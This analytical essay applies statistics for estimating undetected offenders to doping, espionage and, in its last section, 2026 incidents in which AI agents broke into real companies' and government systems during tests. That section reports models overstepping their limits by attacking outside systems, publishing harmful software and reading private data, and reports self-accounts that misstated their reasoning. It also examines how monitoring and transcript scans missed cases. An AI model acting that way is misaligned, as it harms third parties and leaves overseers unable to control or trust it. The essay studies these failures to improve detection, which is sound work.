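The researchers had tried another anonymous method at the same two events. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement had a 50% chance of being true, so athletes who hadn't doped should report two on average, and any excess in the group's average should come from doping. In *Hidden figures*, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) used these answers to estimate that 21.2% of athletes at the World Championships and 10.6% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped. Petróczi was also an author of the first study.

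These lower figures required a correction. Athletes at the World Championships reported an average of only 1.8 true statements, which taken literally means that minus 20% of them had doped, so some must have reported too few. Petróczi and colleagues assumed that some athletes ignored the instructions and picked a low number at random, and estimated that 32% of respondents at the World Championships did this.

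Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) disputed this interpretation in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*. They suggested that some athletes lost count because they had to keep the total in their heads. When the researchers assumed that each true statement had some chance of being left out, the same answers implied that at least 36.7% and 39.9% had doped. Overall, the two models fitted the answers about equally well.

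The best evidence for choosing between the higher and lower doping estimates comes from a question about vitamins and other legal supplements, which athletes have little reason to hide. Other studies suggest that about 70% of elite athletes take them. The original survey's estimate for the Pan-Arab Games was 70.1%, but the model behind the lower doping figures gave only 8.6%, which is a strong reason to doubt its 10.6% estimate for doping at the same event. This doesn't prove that the higher doping estimates are right, because athletes who answer honestly about vitamins may still lie about doping.

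The same disagreement appears beyond these two events. Petróczi and colleagues described a study by James and colleagues in which the birthday-question method put past-year doping at 55.4%, while the statement-counting method put it at 12.8%. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, which used direct questions, reported that between 6.5% and 9.2% of the athletes surveyed admitted using a banned substance or method without an exemption in the previous year. They were a different group of athletes, and some may have lied, so that result can't settle the dispute. The surveys make it very likely that the tests missed most dopers in 2011, but they don't show whether the true share at the World Championships was nearer 20% or 40%.

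### Retesting stored samples

Anti-doping authorities can also keep athletes' samples for up to ten years and retest them when laboratories get better at detecting a drug or investigators receive new information. The samples don't change, so any additional cases are ones the first tests missed.

*Institutional initiatives of the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping policies* gives the results for two completed rounds of retesting:

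| Olympic Games | Samples first tested | Positive | Samples retested | Positive on retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | 4,800 | 6 | 1,053 | 54 |
| London 2012 | 5,000 | 7 | 2,727 | 73 |

The original tests produced 13 of the 140 positives now known, or about 9%. They caught at most that share of the doping, because the retests also miss some drugs and can't detect anything that had already left the athlete's body when the sample was taken. Athletes lost 31 medals because of the London retests.

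Weightlifting accounted for a large share of the late cases. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues, in *Doping practices in international weightlifting*, counted 61 lifters exposed by retests, 25 from the Beijing Games and 36 from the London Games, of whom 34 had won medals. Laboratories had discovered long-lasting traces that some drugs leave in the body, and then looked for them in selected samples. According to *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior*, retests uncovered 57% of the 134 doping violations that affected medals at the Summer Games from 1968 to 2012.

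Because the authorities choose which samples to retest, we can't assume that the rest contain positives at the same rate. About 5% of the retested Beijing samples were positive, but applying that rate to all 4,800 would probably overestimate the total if investigators started with the athletes they most suspected. Counts from stored samples can also be right-truncated, meaning that they leave out cases not yet detected. Retesting for the Tokyo Games continues until 2031 and for Paris until 2034, so the few positives known so far don't show that athletes there were cleaner.

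### Which methods could work for espionage?

Retesting is the most practical of these methods for a secret service. The service could keep its access logs, travel reports and financial disclosures, and search them again when it learns a new sign of espionage. The American codebreakers did much the same with Soviet telegrams, working on the same ones until 1980. If a new search of the same records finds ten spies and the old search had found only two of them, the old search caught at most 20% of the spies whom those records could reveal. The calculation would still leave out any spy who left no trace in the records.

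A sudden rise in scrutiny could work too, but only in unusual circumstances. For example, a contractor who carries out background checks might turn out to have been negligent, leading the government to thoroughly reinvestigate everyone he cleared. If those people are otherwise like their colleagues, the comparison would resemble the Andersen study. Reinvestigating an office where a spy has just been caught would be less useful, since a foreign service may have targeted that office. The group would also have to be large. If one employee in 500 is a spy, a group the size of Andersen's 353 clients would contain fewer than one spy on average. The government would need to reinvestigate about 3,500 people to expect even seven spies, the number of cases behind the least stable Andersen ratio.

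Joint models need records of many investigations, including those that found nothing, and the cases must have been assigned to investigators without regard to prior suspicion. A service might have such records for routine checks of its staff. But so few spies are known that the answer would depend largely on the assumed form of the model. The method is better suited to common offenses, such as failing to report foreign contacts.

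Capture-recapture needs two independent lists, and the same caught spy must be able to appear on both. Arrest records don't qualify. A service that obtained a rival's full list of agents would have an archive and hardly need an estimate. A service could use its internal suspicions instead, but it would have to confirm which of them were correct.

Anonymous surveys are the least promising method. Few spies would trust a survey from their own security office, however well it disguised their answers, and the disguise adds too much noise. If one in 500 employees were a spy, a survey of 100,000 people using the doping survey's method would have a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points, almost as large as the true rate of 0.2%. If 1% of employees pressed yes by mistake, they would add about 1.2 points to the estimate, six times the true rate.

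## When does finding no traitors count as evidence of loyalty?

Apart from anonymous surveys, the methods in the previous section need at least a few known offenders. Many organizations have searched for traitors and found none. Whether that should reassure them depends on how likely they were to catch a traitor if they had one.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that a check has a probability d of exposing a traitor and a probability f of wrongly flagging a loyal person. The value of a clean result is its likelihood ratio:

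likelihood ratio = chance that a loyal person passes ÷ chance that a traitor passes = (1 − f) ÷ (1 − d)

When someone passes a check, we should multiply the odds that he is loyal by how often loyal people pass divided by how often traitors do. If both pass equally often, this ratio is 1 and our opinion shouldn't change.

For example, suppose one employee in 500 is a traitor and the check never flags a loyal person. If the check catches half of all traitors, the ratio is 2, and someone who passes has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a traitor. If it catches only a tenth of them, the chance is about 1 in 555, barely lower than the 1 in 500 before the check. It would have to catch 99% of traitors to bring the chance down to about 1 in 50,000.

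The same reasoning limits how many traitors a whole organization could have. If a share b of its n employees are traitors, the chance of catching none of them is:

(1 − b × d)^n ≈ e^(−n × b × d)

This falls to 5% when n × b × d is about 3. So if a search of n people finds nobody, the 95% upper limit on the base rate is about 3 ÷ (n × d). With any higher base rate, a search would come up empty less than one time in 20. For 1,000 employees, the limits are:

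| Detection rate | Upper limit on the base rate | Traitors among the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 3 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 6 |
| 10% | 3% | 30 |
| 1% | 30% | 300 |
| 0.3% or less | none | up to 1,000 |

If nobody knows the detection rate, we can't tell which row applies, and the clean record sets no useful limit.

The formula also assumes that the check catches or misses each traitor independently. Suppose instead that one foreign service trains them all, and its training has a 50% chance of defeating the check completely. The organization would then have at least a 50% chance of finding no traitors, whether it had five or 50.

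### The CIA's agents in Cuba

Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected to the United States in June 1987. He told the Americans that nearly every spy the CIA had recruited in Cuba since the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 was a double agent working for Havana.

Brian Latell, a retired CIA analyst who interviewed Aspillaga in 2007, later wrote a book about Cuban intelligence. In *Castro's Secrets*, a review of the book for a CIA journal, Coffey (2012) reported that Cuba had discovered and turned more than four dozen of the CIA's spies and had also offered the agency recruits of its own. Another reviewer, Bicheno, in *Spies of the Caribbean*, dated the deception from the early 1960s to the summer of 1987, about 25 years. Individual agents didn't necessarily last that long. One Cuban told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that he had been on the CIA's payroll for about seven years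 while working against it. CIA officials declined to comment.

Much of this depends on Aspillaga's word. According to the Kirkus review of *Castro's Secrets* (2012), many of the book's new claims come from Latell's conversations with Aspillaga, and a defector has reason to make his secrets sound important. Coffey found the book "uneven and scattershot".

But the Cuban government confirmed the basic story. Time reported that Cuban television had spent six weeks showing a documentary in which double agents came forward to expose alleged American spies. The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* described footage of supposed American diplomats collecting bags and leaving electronic gear in woods outside Havana, apparently unaware of the camera. The government had reasons to exaggerate, but it would have been hard to invent all this. So there is good evidence that many of the CIA's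 agents in Cuba were double agents. The claim that "nearly every" one was is less certain, because Coffey's review doesn't give the total number of CIA agents there.

The review also doesn't say which checks the double agents had passed, so we can't use the case to judge the polygraph or any other particular test. We can still use the formula in reverse to get a rough upper limit on the detection rate of all the CIA's checks together. If there were 48 double agents and the CIA had exposed none of them before Aspillaga defected, the limit is about 3 ÷ 48, or 6%. That may be too low. If the CIA had quietly dropped another 20 double agents whom Latell didn't count, it had caught 20 of 68, or 29%. The limit is also rough because one service ran all these agents, so their escapes weren't independent.

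Some of what makes an agent look reliable would have been worthless as evidence of loyalty in Cuba, because a competent double agent also keeps his appointments and delivers his reports. Avoiding arrest should even have counted against an agent. Suppose that a genuine agent had a 50% chance of avoiding arrest for ten years, while a double agent had no risk of arrest. Ten years without an arrest would then double the odds that an agent was a double agent. If the CIA had started with an estimate of 10%, it should have ended at 18%.

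The United States also had a fairly clean record at home. Zee News repeated Latell's figures, which show only four arrests of Cuban spies between 1959 and 1995. The number rose more than tenfold between 1998 and 2011, after American counterintelligence stepped up its efforts. Cuba may have sent more spies in the later period, but at least some of those caught, such as Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers, had already been active in the earlier one.

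### James Angleton's search for a mole

In Cuba, the CIA trusted agents because it had found too little evidence against them. James Angleton, who ran the agency's counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, made the opposite mistake with its own officers and with Soviet defectors. When he found no evidence of treason, he took its absence as a sign that the traitor was skilled.

Angleton's initial suspicion was reasonable. Kim Philby, the British officer who spied for Moscow, had been a close contact of his, and the Soviets had placed agents in several Western services. In the survey *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, the CIA historian Robarge (2009) judged that Angleton was justified in presuming that they had got into the CIA too. Angleton went wrong in how he handled later evidence.

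Much of it came from Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961. According to Royden (2011), in *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"*, Golitsyn at first knew of only one Soviet agent in the CIA, code-named Sasha, who had worked in Germany. He ruled out any agent as senior as a country desk officer. But by October 1964 he was naming five CIA employees as Soviet agents and saying there could be 30. Sasha was real. He was Igor Orlov, a contract agent who had already stopped working for the CIA. The other accusations came from Golitsyn's reading of CIA files and his ideas about how the KGB operated.

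Angleton and Golitsyn reasoned that the KGB was running a vast deception, which could work only if agents inside the CIA reported on its effects. They therefore treated the agents' existence as certain and only their names as unknown. This made it easy to explain away other defectors. Yuriy Nosenko, a KGB officer who first contacted the CIA in 1962, exposed a Soviet spy in the British Admiralty, but Angleton and Golitsyn concluded that Moscow had sent him to protect its agents in the CIA. By the same reasoning, any Soviet volunteer who vouched for Nosenko was another fake.

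The CIA isolated and interrogated Nosenko for more than three years. The examiner who gave him his first polygraph test said he had been told beforehand that Nosenko was a fake and that the test was meant to break his story. In 1968 the CIA's Office of Security concluded that Nosenko was genuine, and the FBI found no good reason to doubt him. Angleton still refused to accept this in January 1969, because doing so would have meant repudiating Golitsyn.

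Officers remained under suspicion even after investigators cleared them. The FBI concluded in 1963 that Peter Karlow was not Sasha, but the CIA still pressed him to resign. The FBI also found no basis for investigating Richard Kovich, but his career stalled. Congress later compensated both Karlow and Kovich's family. In 1970, Angleton's own staff cleared David Murphy, who ran the CIA's Soviet division, but Angleton continued to distrust him.

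A simple identity shows what is wrong with this kind of reasoning. For any test that a suspect either passes or fails:

chance of guilt before the test = (chance of a pass × chance of guilt after a pass) + (chance of a fail × chance of guilt after a fail)

The chance of guilt before a test is a weighted average of the chances after a pass and after a fail, so the two results can't both raise it. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that an officer is a traitor and an 80% chance that he will pass. If a pass would lower our suspicion to 5%, a fail has to raise it to 30%. A pass can also raise suspicion, if traitors pass more often than loyal people do, but then a fail has to lower it. In the Cuban example, ten years without an arrest could raise suspicion because an arrest would have been good evidence that the agent was genuine.

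Angleton's method could not produce evidence of loyalty. If a defector confirmed that there were Soviet agents in the CIA, Angleton counted that as evidence for them, and if a defector cast doubt on them, Angleton concluded that the defector had been sent to protect them. His suspicion would be at least as strong whatever a defector said, so it didn't come from the evidence.

Such reasoning can cast suspicion on anyone. Robarge noted that Clare Petty, who had worked on Angleton's staff, came to believe that Angleton was either a fraud or a KGB asset. By then the search had damaged the CIA's Soviet operations about as much as a real Soviet agent could have hoped to. An internal CIA study concluded that this "mirror reading" had made it harder to develop new sources.

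### The FBI's case against Brian Kelley

In the 1990s the FBI made a similar mistake while looking for a Russian spy who was reportedly even more damaging than Aldrich Ames. It believed from early on that the spy worked at the CIA, and it settled on Brian Kelley, a loyal CIA officer. The spy was one of the FBI's own agents, Robert Hanssen, whom it eventually identified from a purchased Russian file.

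The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), which doesn't name Kelley, judged this choice understandable at first. An extensive investigation then found no conclusive evidence against him, but the FBI became convinced of his guilt and sent the Justice Department a 70-page report describing him as a significant KGB mole.

CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* described two of the tests Kelley had passed. In one, the FBI gave him a polygraph under a pretext. In the other, a stranger came to his door, said that friends were worried about him and offered him a passport and a way out of the country. Kelley reported the visit the next morning. His lawyer said the investigators took both results as signs of a perfect spy, who could beat the polygraph and see through the ruse. When the FBI obtained a recording of the real spy and the voice wasn't Kelley's, the hard-liners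 on the team suggested that he had used an intermediary.

The lawyer isn't a neutral source. David Szady, who ran the investigation, insisted that the facts known at the time justified the focus on Kelley, and CBS News reported that about a third of the investigators believed Kelley. But the Inspector General found that the squad had been so committed to its theory that it "lost a measure of objectivity".

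The perfect-spy theory could make Kelley's results count as evidence of guilt only if spies were more likely than loyal officers to pass both tests. Suppose, for illustration, that an investigator was 90% sure of Kelley's guilt, that 84% of loyal officers and 20% of spies pass the polygraph, and that 90% of loyal officers would report the stranger. Suppose also that any spy who could beat the polygraph would certainly report him, which is the assumption most favorable to the theory. The chance of passing both tests is then 76% for a loyal officer (0.84 × 0.9) and 20% for a spy. The likelihood ratio is 3.8 in favor of loyalty, so the results should lower the investigator's confidence in Kelley's guilt from 90% to 70%.

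The FBI accepted much weaker evidence of its own employees' loyalty. After it learned in late 1986 that the Soviets had arrested its two most important KGB sources, it set up a task force to find out whether an FBI employee had betrayed them. Document controls were so poor that the task force couldn't determine who had had access to the two cases, and it didn't investigate any of the employees who knew about them. In September 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, although Hanssen had betrayed both men in October 1985.

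That finding was almost no evidence of loyalty, because the search had almost no chance of catching Hanssen. Before late 2000, the FBI hadn't opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees as part of that search. Its routine security wasn't much more likely to catch him. In 25 years he never took a polygraph test or filled in a financial disclosure form, and he had only one background reinvestigation.

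Yet when Thomas Kimmel, a senior FBI agent, suggested in February 1999 that the spy might be in the FBI, he was told that the bureau was 99.9% sure it had none. Starting from even odds, the FBI could have reached that certainty only with a search that misses just one spy in 1,000. It had barely searched its own ranks, but it gave great weight to having found no spy there and disregarded the results of a thorough search of Kelley's life.

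### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A search that catches more traitors usually accuses more loyal people as well. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrated this with 10,000 imaginary government employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumed a polygraph more accurate than the research supports, and calculated the results for two thresholds. The last two columns follow from its counts:

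| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass | Chance that someone who fails is a spy | Chance that someone who passes is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 | 1 in 201 | 1 in 4,197 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 1,245 |

Before the test, each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. At the second threshold, passing hardly changes this, because loyal employees are only about 1.2 times as likely to pass as spies are, even though the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly. At the first threshold they are 4.2 times as likely to pass, so a pass is some evidence of loyalty, but security officers must clear about 200 loyal suspects for every spy.

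The detection rate also depends on those follow-up investigations. Suppose the agency uses the first threshold, investigates all 1,606 people who fail and confirms no spies. If the investigators would recognize every spy among them, d is 0.8 and the upper limit is 3 ÷ (10,000 × 0.8), or about four spies in 10,000 people. But with so many people to investigate, they might confirm only one in four of the spies who failed, which would lower d to 0.2 and raise the limit to 15 spies. That is the same limit as if the agency had used the stricter threshold and investigated 41 people perfectly. The National Research Council pointed out that doctors who screen for rare diseases with an imperfect test can use a more accurate one on patients who test positive, but no such test exists for people who fail a polygraph.

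Hanssen's record stayed clean partly because the FBI didn't give its employees random polygraph tests. Managers in the bureau's National Security Division argued for them after Ames's arrest in 1994, but its leaders refused, largely because they worried about false positives. That worry was reasonable, but an agency that avoids false alarms by not testing its employees can't cite the lack of failed tests as evidence of their loyalty.

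### Checks tried on known traitors

The 80% and 20% in the table are hypothetical, and nobody has measured how well a polygraph catches real spies during routine screening. The National Research Council based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies of specific incidents, usually mock crimes in which volunteers had little to lose by being caught. The council concluded that accuracy in screening is almost certainly lower, and that spies trained to manipulate their responses might lower it further.

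Long experience cannot replace this measurement. An article from the Center for Inquiry (2005) described a polygraph examiner who told Minnesota's legislature in 1975 that he had given more than 20,000 tests and had "never been shown to have made a mistake". If every mistake were discovered, this record would put his error rate below 3 ÷ 20,000, or 0.015%. But examiners mostly use the polygraph when other evidence is weak, so they often have nothing that would reveal a mistake. If only one mistake in 1,000 were discovered, the same record would be consistent with an error rate of 15%.

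The British had a much better check on German spies during the Second World War. As Royden recounted, they identified virtually all the German agents in England and turned many of them into double agents. They could also read most of Germany's radio messages, including those exchanged with its agents. An agent who was still loyal to Germany would probably have shown up in these messages, so finding no sign of one was evidence that none remained. Angleton admired this operation, but he had no comparable access to the KGB's communications.

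A service without such a source can measure its own checks by staging betrayals. Without warning the security officers, it might ask trusted employees to copy files they don't need or make unexplained cash deposits, then count how many the officers catch. If they catch all 30 of 30, the detection rate for this kind of behavior is probably at least 90%. A search of 1,000 people that finds no traitors would then put the base rate below about 0.33%. If the officers catch only three, the true detection rate could be as low as 2.8%, and the upper limit on the base rate rises to about 11%. Developers of AI systems can run such tests far more easily, by planting known misbehavior in the transcripts their monitors check.

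These limits apply only if the staged cases are as hard to catch as real ones. An employee who copies files clumsily is easier to catch than someone trained by Cuban intelligence, and tests modeled on known spies would favor the kinds that get caught. But even an easy test can show that a check is useless. Hanssen repeatedly searched the FBI's computer system for his own name and address and for the places where he left packages for the Russians. The system could record searches, but the FBI didn't review the records unless someone had made an allegation. If the FBI had asked another agent to run the same searches as a test, it could have learned within weeks that nobody was reviewing them.

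## How late have AI developers found their models' misbehavior?

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, discovered that some of its stored transcripts showed Claude breaking into the systems of real companies. A transcript records what a model read, wrote and did in one run. The earliest of these transcripts that Anthropic found that month were from April. Nobody had reviewed them, just as nobody at the FBI had reviewed the records of Robert Hanssen's computer searches.

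Because developers keep such records, they can date an act they initially missed, which makes discovery lags easier to measure for AI models than for spies. But the list of known incidents, like the lists of spies, contains only what somebody found.

### The dated cases

The incidents below involve AI agents, models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks by themselves. In each case, agents acted on outside systems without permission, mostly during testing or training. The table covers cases public by November 16, 2026, and all dates are in that year.

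| Developer and case | Act | Developer found it | Made public | Discovery lag | What led to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | September 9 | About 7 months | Gathering transcripts for an outside investigator |
| Anthropic: three incidents with other Claude models | April or later | July 24 | July 30 | About 3 months for the earliest | A review prompted by OpenAI's announcement |
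| Google: Gemini | May | Not known | September | Not known | Not known |
| OpenAI: unauthorized use of an access key | May 15 | May 25 | September 16 | 10 days | Not known |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June | August | By September 30 | About 2 months | Not known |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 9–13 | July 20 | July 16 by the victim, July 21 by OpenAI | 11 days | The victim announced it first |
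| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 in a British government test | Not known | By August 4 | August 4 | Not known | The testers noticed |
| OpenAI: a training run | September 20 | September 20 | By September 25 | Minutes | OpenAI's own monitoring |
| Google: Gemini agents run by another company | October 20 | Not known | November 16 | Not known | The website's owner noticed |

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions that OpenAI's agents took between July 9 and July 13, and the company announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It didn't yet know the full extent, and by July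 30 it had added four more services to the list of those its agent had accessed (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*).

The dates in the Australian row and the first Google row are less well documented than the others, so the two-month lag is approximate. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance program. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) described an Australian forensic investigation into an agent that read nonpublic files and wrote others to an internal government server.

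The newest case involves a model's users as well as its developer. Trajectory Labs, a research company, told agents to obtain the official answers to nonexistent problems in a mathematics test belonging to Epoch AI, a research organization, and never to give up. On October 20 about 40 agents began looking for ways into Epoch's website, and Epoch noticed. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but that Epoch couldn't confirm this independently.

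The table leaves out some lesser acts that had equally long lags. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* described an OpenAI model that uploaded a file to a public website in October 2025 so it could cite the file as a source. This appears to be the case that Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* listed as discovered on May 25, 2026. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to find it and almost four more months to announce it.

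### How Anthropic found its four incidents

On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. Anthropic then decided to check whether Claude had done anything similar, and began its review on July 23, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 evaluation runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500.

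All six runs tested hacking skill. Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company and was told that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, the machines were in fact connected to the internet. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the last, an internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

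On July 27 Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organizations whose systems Claude had entered. It reached two of them before publishing its account on July 30, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic was also arranging for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a batch that the July review had missed, although the runs in it also had internet access. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system.

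According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model had accidentally made its assigned task impossible and tried to abandon it, but a fault in the test prevented it from stopping. It then gained administrator-level access to a stranger's system and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model used up its computing budget.

Anthropic next widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first stage selected the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, the scan found the same four incidents and no other case of similar or worse severity.

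METR's agreement with Anthropic initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. It gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings by mid-November. Its November 5 report on Anthropic is separate from the investigation of the incidents and covers how much AI accelerates the company's research, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

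### Why the first search missed the January case

The July review missed the January case because it never examined the transcripts that contained it. Even a perfect detector, applied to the same 141,006 runs, would have missed it. So the failure was one of coverage, not of sensitivity. The two multiply:

share of incidents found = share of incidents in the searched records × sensitivity

The July review covered three of the four known incidents and found all three. A complete list of the runs with internet access would have led Anthropic to the fourth in July, but a more sensitive detector would not have changed the result.

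Anthropic had no list of the runs that could have reached the internet, because nobody knew that the machines were online. It wrote that it had relied on an agentic search, in which AI agents look for the relevant material, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. It discovered that a case was missing only because METR needed the files for its outside investigation, which had not yet reported any findings.

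The wider scan also provides some evidence about the sensitivity of the July review. It found the three original incidents again, so it must have covered at least some of the same runs, and it found nothing as serious that the first review had missed. But both searches relied on AI models to find the cases, so they may have missed the same ones, as the two lists in capture-recapture can.

### What a clean scan of 481 million transcripts can rule out

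A search of 481 million transcripts that finds nothing new sounds very reassuring, but the number of transcripts matters less than it seems to. Suppose that they contain N further incidents and that the scan has a probability d of catching each one, independently of the others. Then:

chance that the scan misses all of them = (1 − d)^N

The formula doesn't include the number of transcripts. If d is 50%, five further incidents would all go undetected only about 3% of the time, so we could be fairly confident there are fewer than five. If d is 10%, even 28 would all go undetected about 5% of the time.

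The scan found all four known incidents again. If it caught only half of such cases, it would have had about a 6% chance of finding all four, so it probably catches more than half of cases like these. However, Anthropic knew what the four looked like when it designed the scan, and an unfamiliar kind of misbehavior might be much harder to recognize. The scan's first stage also looked only for signs of internet access, so it could have discarded transcripts in which a model did harm entirely within the company's own systems.

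The remaining incidents look rare as a share of all runs because there are so many transcripts, but that share depends on which runs we count. The 141,006 runs in the July review were those in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and many may have given it no reason to use the internet.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a much higher rate in a much narrower group of runs. It deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledged that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of the 43 runs, or 21%. That is about 5,000 times the rate in the July review. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI tested one model under conditions that made trouble more likely and appears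 to have counted a wider range of actions. Either rate would be a very poor estimate of how often Claude misbehaves under the other's conditions.

### Recognizing what had happened

Developers can find a transcript without understanding why the model acted as it did. On July 30, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (their tendency to act as their developers intend). It said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. This explanation relied heavily on the models' own written reasoning.

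By September 9, Anthropic had changed its mind. It now thought that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they had been reckless about the possible harm. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". If we date discovery to the day the company recognized the incidents as misalignment, the lags in the table grow by more than six weeks.

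As in Melita Norwood's case, the lag depends on what we count as discovery. This matters for AI incidents because a company that thinks it has a badly configured test will fix the test, and may leave the model alone in the meantime.

### Who noticed first

Outsiders prompted most of the discoveries whose origins we know. Hugging Face announced an intrusion, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's announcement then led Anthropic to search its own records, and METR's investigation led Anthropic to the missing batch. Five of the incidents in the table were therefore discovered because Hugging Face noticed a break-in. If it had missed the break-in, the transcripts of the other four might have remained unread for much longer.

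*California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, noted that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months after they occurred, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten websites that the company hadn't disclosed.

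Neither of the organizations that Anthropic first reached had noticed an intrusion, but this sample is too biased to show that victims rarely notice. If a victim had noticed an intrusion and traced it to Anthropic, the company would have heard about it earlier, so the July review could find only incidents that no victim had already reported. The two cases do show that a developer can't rely on complaints to learn about its models' behavior.

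A victim can notice an attack without the developer ever hearing of it. When Mythos 5 published harmful software, the registry's automatic security system removed it within an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident only when it read its own transcripts. The registry had no obvious way to know that an AI model in a test had written the software, just as the CIA couldn't tell who had taken its missing satellite manuals.

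Early detection doesn't necessarily stop the harm either. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so even a careful review the next morning would often have come too late. California alleges that OpenAI detected the September 20 case within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

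### Why the recent months look better

Developers seem to get much faster at finding misbehavior as we read down the table. The lag was about seven months for the January case, three for the earliest April case, two for the June case, 11 days in early July and minutes in September.

Some of this improvement is probably real. Anthropic now has monitors that halt a test or training run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and if California's account is right, OpenAI's monitoring worked quickly in September. But right truncation, the absence of cases that haven't been found yet, would produce much the same pattern even if detection hadn't improved. An act committed on September 20 and found by November 16 can have a lag of at most 57 days. If another model's misbehavior that day takes as long to find as the January case did, we won't hear of it until about April 2027.

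The lags also depend on when companies chose to look. In the espionage calculations, an offender faced some chance of discovery every year. Anthropic apparently had almost no chance of finding its first three incidents until it started searching, and then it found them within a day. An incident from April therefore had a lag of three months, but the lag would have been a few weeks if Anthropic had run the same search in May. These lags mostly measure how long the transcripts went unread, not how hard the misbehavior was to recognize.

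OpenAI had still not finished its search in the autumn. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that the company had notified more than 100 organizations about misaligned activity by its agents by September 26. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reported that four of them were Australian government bodies. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reported that OpenAI was going through about 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes) and had said this would take months. Any count of incidents from 2026 is therefore likely to rise, as the count of spies who began in the 1980s did.

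### What developers look for and what they announce

A public list of AI incidents has passed through two filters:

public incidents = incidents that occurred × share found × share announced

A lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on November 16 gives a rough idea of the second filter. According to the complaint, OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. If both numbers are right, the company had disclosed at most about a third of the cases it knew of. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) added that outside researchers had also discovered fewer than 80.

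No court has tested these allegations, and losing control of an agent isn't the same as a successful attack. OpenAI objected that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Developers may also count incidents differently. Anthropic counted four runs against one company as a single incident, while another developer might count four. We also can't tell from the complaint what share of all cases OpenAI found, regardless of what share of its known cases it announced.

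On September 16, OpenAI published rules for reporting misalignment, along with six new cases. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quoted its admission that earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Under the new rules, any employee can propose a case, but senior staff decide whether to publish it. OpenAI also warned that the reports don't show how often misalignment occurs.

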